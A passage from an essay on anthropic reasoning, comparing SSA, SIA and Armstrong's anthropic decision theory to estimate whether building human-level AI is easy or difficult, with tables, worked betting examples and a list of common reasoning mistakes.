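One success would be much less informative if we allowed more than two possible success rates. Suppose every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any evidence, and we use SSA with people at our stage as the reference class. If humans build human-level AI, the expected rate for other civilisations rises from one half to two thirds, and the probability that most civilisations succeed rises from 50% to 75%. Only very low rates become hard to believe. The probability of a rate below 1% falls from 1% to 0.01%.

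Building human-level AI on Earth would prove that a workable design exists and that evolved beings can find it, but not that other civilisations avoid war or permanent bans for long enough to find it. Anyone who still believed in difficult engineering after we had succeeded would have to attribute any failures by other civilisations mainly to causes like these, or to some advantage that humans have and others lack.

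We could easily overlook such an advantage. Shulman and Bostrom note that an innovation such as sonar may be easy to evolve only under its planet's conditions, so bats could be common on planets like Earth but rare elsewhere. Likewise, current AI methods depend on enormous amounts of text and on cheap computer chips that companies first made for other purposes. If most civilisations at our stage have computers but much less text to learn from, they could find AI hard to build even if we find it easy.

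What other civilisations have achieved hardly matters for a forecast about Earth. Someone who wants to know whether a bridge will hold learns more by inspecting it than by estimating how often other bridges fail. We can examine our own AI research in detail, and much of what we find bears directly on whether it will succeed. Evidence about other civilisations depends entirely on assumed numbers of minds and a disputed choice of rule.

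Anyone who applies SSA or SIA consistently has to take the starting odds into account. If one in five failing civilisations gets this far, the chance that humans succeed is 81% from one starting point and 10% from the other. The gap narrows as the direct evidence improves. If only one in a thousand gets this far, both starting points give at least a 95% chance. Forecasters can also investigate *s*, the share of failing civilisations that get this far, by listing the remaining problems and seeing which get solved, whereas they have no way to count the civilisations.

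Forecasters should use this evidence only once. Progress in AI makes the easy-engineering hypothesis more likely, which in turn makes it more likely that we will build human-level AI. The table's final figures already include both effects, so a forecaster who starts from the 81% and raises it because models are improving quickly has counted the same progress twice.

Further results would be new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests watching for AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and for the point at which AI does more than half of AI research. Research agents that could recognise a dead end and choose a better question would be at least as informative, because the agents in the two rejected papers failed at this.

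## Combining conflicting answers and acting on them

Better evidence about our own AI research will bring the answers from SSA and SIA closer together, but a forecaster who needs a number today still has to deal with the disagreement. Shulman and Bostrom recommend considering the results of both rules until somebody settles the dispute, but they do not say how to combine them. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of the two answers.

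### Averaging the answers

Suppose that AI does not spread through space, that nobody runs simulations, and that we give a weight of one third each to SSA with people at our stage as the reference class, SSA with AIs included in the reference class, and SIA.

| Rule | Probability of easy engineering, before counting our AI progress | Probability if humans have built human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
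| SSA, people at our stage | 50% | 98.9% |
| SSA, all minds including AIs | 1.2% | 52% |
| SIA | 50% | 98.9% |
| Average | 34% | 83% |

The first and third rules agree here, so the average depends only on the weight given to the second. Each additional ten percentage points of weight on the second rule lowers the average by about five points. A forecaster who gives it 10% instead of a third gets an average of 45% before and 94% after.

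The method doesn't determine the weights. SSA has two thirds of the total weight here only because the table lists two versions of it. If SSA and SIA each get half, and the two versions split SSA's half, the first average rises from 34% to 38%.

The average also changes with the assumptions about AI. If AI takes over its region, SIA favours difficult engineering, as the second rule does, and the first average falls to 17%. If AI stays at home but 1% of artificial minds are simulated people in our position, the average is 50%. That figure reflects disagreement between the rules, which give 90%, 50% and 10%, rather than a lack of opinion.

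### Should the weights change?

The 83% in the table comes from updating each rule separately and then averaging the results with the old weights. A forecaster could instead average first, which gives 34%, and then multiply the corresponding odds by 90, the likelihood ratio for our success, to get 98%.

The two methods differ because the second also changes the rules' weights. Before humans succeeded, their chance of building human-level AI was 45.5% under the first and third rules, but 2% under SSA with AIs in the reference class. Their success is therefore strong evidence against that rule, and its weight falls from a third to about 2%.

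The choice between fixed and changing weights already matters for a forecast made in late 2026. If one in five civilisations that fail to build human-level AI gets as far as we have, the chance that humans will build it is 57% with fixed weights and 69% with changing ones.

One reason to keep the weights fixed is that a rule of reasoning is not a claim about the universe, so success on one planet does not seem to show whether AIs belong in the reference class. But fixed weights make a forecaster inconsistent over time. Today's averages imply that if humans succeed, the probability of easy engineering is 98%. A forecaster who keeps the weights fixed plans to say 83% when that happens, which contradicts their own conditional forecast and could let a bookmaker profit from them. For evidence like this, the case for letting the weights change is stronger.

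However, if a forecaster treated SIA's multiplier, the number of people in our position, as a measure of how well SIA had predicted our own existence, SIA would gain 10¹⁴ times as much credit as either version of SSA in the example. The average would then just be SIA's answer. In Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of easy and hard evolution, where the numbers of observers differ by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even a tiny initial weight on SIA would outweigh everything else.

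But the size of the multiplier has no meaning outside SIA. An SIA user can count people singly or in trillions and get the same probabilities, because the units cancel. One could also read SIA as treating you as one of a vast number of possible people, nearly all of whom never exist. Your existence would then be very improbable under SIA and far more probable under SSA, which takes it for granted. Updating on your existence can therefore push SIA's weight close to 1 or close to 0, depending on a choice that is not part of SIA. It seems safer to change the weights only for evidence to which every rule gives a definite probability, such as the success or failure of AI research.

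If the weights ignore our existence, averaging the answers from SSA and SIA makes extreme odds much less extreme. The presumptuous philosopher uses SIA to declare one theory a trillion times as likely as another. Häggström (2022) describes a counterpart who reaches the same odds using SSA and the reasoning of the doomsday argument. In each case, the other assumption would leave the physicists' even odds unchanged, so weighting SSA and SIA equally reduces a trillion to one to 3 to 1.

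Even so, giving SIA a small weight can greatly raise the probability of a wild hypothesis. Suppose you give a one-in-a-trillion prior to a hypothesis on which there are 10³⁰ times as many people in your position. SIA makes it almost certain, so even if SIA has a weight of only 1%, the average is about 1%, which is ten billion times the prior. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?* raises the concern that an AI using SIA would give in to baseless threats involving astronomical amounts of suffering, a problem known as Pascal's mugging, and notes that mixing SIA with SSA mostly fails to solve it. A 1% probability is more than enough to control a decision when the stakes are that large.

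Another approach is to look for conclusions that all the principles share. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applies three principles to the Great Filter and notes that "at most one of them is correct". All three imply that human extinction is a greater risk than people would otherwise think, although SSA gives different results for some parameters. A forecaster can therefore raise their estimate of the risk without first choosing a principle, at least where SSA agrees. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* adds that, under SIA, dangers that could be the filter deserve more attention relative to dangers such as AI that could not.

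The three rules in the table share few conclusions about easy and difficult engineering. If we ignore simulations, none of them favours easy engineering, so counting observers alone gives no reason to raise its odds. That conclusion no longer holds under all three rules once we count simulated people.

### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets aside the question of which probability is right. His agents use the odds an outsider would give and choose the policy that would turn out best if everyone facing the same choice followed it.

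He works through a bet on a fair coin. One person wakes up in a room if it lands heads, and two identical people wake up in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the two people on tails are identical, they will make the same decision, so a policy of buying leads to one purchase on heads and two on tails.

Suppose the coupon costs £*x* and the people care about everyone's total winnings. Their expected gain is

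½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If they care about average winnings instead, the second purchase on tails makes no difference to the average. The expected gain is ½ − *x*, and they should pay no more than 50p. SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, and SSA, with the people in the experiment as the reference class, gives it 1/2. The first group therefore bets like SIA users and the second like SSA users, though nobody in either group has given up the ordinary odds of one half.

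The same method works for easy engineering. Suppose everyone at our stage can buy a ticket that pays £1 if engineering is easy, and that a pound does everyone the same amount of good. An unconscious machine sells the tickets, as Armstrong stipulates for his own bet, so we don't need to count a seller's losses. We also assume that the ordinary odds of easy engineering are even and that AI does not spread to other worlds.

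On either hypothesis, 10¹⁴ people face this choice. For an agent who values total welfare, the expected gain from a policy of buying is

½ × 10¹⁴ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × 10¹⁴ × *x* = 10¹⁴ × (½ − *x*)

which is positive below 50p. This is how an SIA user would bet.

An agent who values the average welfare of all minds has to divide the winnings among everyone who exists. There are 901 minds for each evolved person if engineering is easy and 11 if it is difficult, so the expected change in the average is

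½ × (1 − *x*)/901 − ½ × *x*/11

This is positive only if the ticket costs less than about 1.2p, which is also the most an SSA user with AIs in the reference class would pay. An agent who averages only over people at our stage divides by 10¹⁴ under both hypotheses and pays up to 50p, like an SSA user with the narrow reference class.

The next table adds the case in which AI takes over its region. In that case, about 1.1 civilisations reach our stage if engineering is easy and 100 if it is difficult.

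| What the agent values | Highest price if AI stays at home | Highest price if AI takes over its region | Bets like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 50p | 1.1p | SIA |
| Average welfare of people at our stage | 50p | 50p | SSA, people at our stage |
| Average welfare of all minds | 1.2p | 1.2p | SSA, all minds |

The price in the last row is low not because the agent is pessimistic about AI, but because a pound won in the easy universe is divided among 82 times as many minds and so raises the average by less.

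Armstrong explains the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose two independent events are equally likely, and one of them would save humanity and lead to a much larger population. An agent who values average welfare can choose a coupon that pays £1 if one event happens or a coupon that pays £1 if the other does. The agent prefers the coupon for the event unrelated to survival, because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. If each event has a 50% chance and survival would make the population a thousand times larger, that coupon is worth about 500 times as much to the agent as the other. The agent thinks survival is exactly as likely as an outsider does, even though this preference looks like a fear of doom.

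The presumptuous philosopher becomes less strange too. An altruist who values total welfare will bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because if that universe is real, an enormous number of philosophers win the same bet. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, since the others' winnings are worth nothing to him. (Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. In his coin example, people who care only about their own body bet like SIA users, while those who would count an identical replacement as themselves bet like SSA users.)

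### What the theory recommends about AI

Finnveden applied this approach in the 2019 model of expanding civilisations. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, people who want to maximise total welfare should act as if there will be other expanding civilisations in the space we could reach, though they need not believe this as an SIA user does. The Center repeats the calculation for people who value average welfare and finds that they should mostly act as if there will be no others.

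The Center adds two complications. If expanding civilisations are likely enough to fight over space, even a person who values total welfare should act as if we will meet none, because fighting would destroy much of the value at stake. If trade with other civilisations would bring large gains, a person who values average welfare should act as if those civilisations exist.

This approach also changes what Grace's argument against an AI explosion implies in practice. The Center weights each possible world by the number of civilisations in our position that go on to expand, and by how much each can achieve. In the pre-emption example, SIA favours difficult engineering by 90 to 1, but about one civilisation per region builds AI on either hypothesis. The odds therefore return to even for a decision that matters only if the civilisation making it goes on to build AI, such as how to make that AI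 safe. A person who values total welfare can have good reason to prepare for success in building AI, even if they expect to lose a bet on easy engineering.

The Center treats simulations similarly. SIA might make you almost certain that you are in one, but the Center bases its decisions on the possibility that we are a real civilisation that will expand, because our choices could then affect vastly more than choices made in a short-lived simulation. If there were a million simulated civilisations for each real one, the real one's choices would need to matter more than a million times as much as a simulated one's to justify this approach.

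### Objections to anthropic decision theory

Anthropic decision theory tells people what to pay for a betting ticket, given what they value, but not whether most civilisations build human-level AI, which may be all they want to know. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* argues that this question has no complete answer until we add some preferences. Giving an event a 10% probability means "I would expect to see" such events about a tenth of the time, but if there are copies of me, it is unclear whether "I" means me, all of us, or some weighted average. This argument is good when the question is which copy you are, but less convincing for the two hypotheses, because whether most civilisations succeed is a fact about the universe that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

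The theory also makes much of the dispute about ethics. Instead of a reference class, forecasters have to agree on whose welfare counts and whether to add it up or average it. They may find this no easier, but the source of their disagreement is clearer.

Another objection is that your buying a ticket does not cause anyone in another civilisation to buy one, so a person who considers only the effects of their own act will see no reason to count the others' winnings. Armstrong answers that agents can adopt the belief that they will decide alike, and that for some choices the belief comes true if they all hold it. This is most plausible for identical copies, but the people of a thousand civilisations are not identical. Armstrong admits that different agents may disagree about how to share the gains, and he sets this bargaining problem aside. He presents the theory as practical, without claiming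 that it is ideal.

Infinite universes are a problem here too. The theory still works if there is a limit to how much an agent can value any outcome. But total welfare has no such limit, and the Center notes that adding it up over an infinite world can make every action look equally good. Some of the proposed repairs make total welfare behave more like average welfare, which would change the bets.

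Combining the theory with SIA is a mistake, because each already accounts for the number of people. In the coin example, someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also counts two purchases on tails would pay up to 80p for the coupon, but the correct maximum for someone who values total winnings is 67p.

### Common mistakes

Five other mistakes can distort the comparison between easy and difficult engineering.

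- Changing the reference class midway can push the odds in either direction. Someone might include AIs at first, which gives 82 to 1 for difficult engineering, then leave them out once humans succeed and announce 90 to 1 for easy. The odds have moved by a factor of more than 7,000 on evidence worth only 90. With AIs in the class throughout, the answer is 1.1 to 1.
- Counting AIs as people in our position makes easy engineering look too likely. An SIA user who does this gets 82 to 1 in its favour when the odds should be even. A warning sign is that the odds keep rising as you assume more AIs per civilisation, even though those AIs know what they are.
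- Treating easy evolution as easy engineering has the same effect. Even certainty about the first supports the second only as far as the link between them allows. Be suspicious if you are equally confident of both.
- If 1% of artificial minds are simulated people in our position, SIA gives 9 to 1 for easy engineering. It is tempting to add that we are probably simulated, that simulated people make up ten times as large a share of the easy universe, and that the odds must therefore be 90 to 1. This counts the simulations twice, again in favour of easy engineering. Only someone who had *learned* that they were in a simulation should give 90 to 1.
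- Treating our AI progress as guaranteed by our existence makes easy engineering look too unlikely, because it throws away real evidence. Forecasters have made this mistake if their odds would be the same had every AI program since the 1950s been useless.
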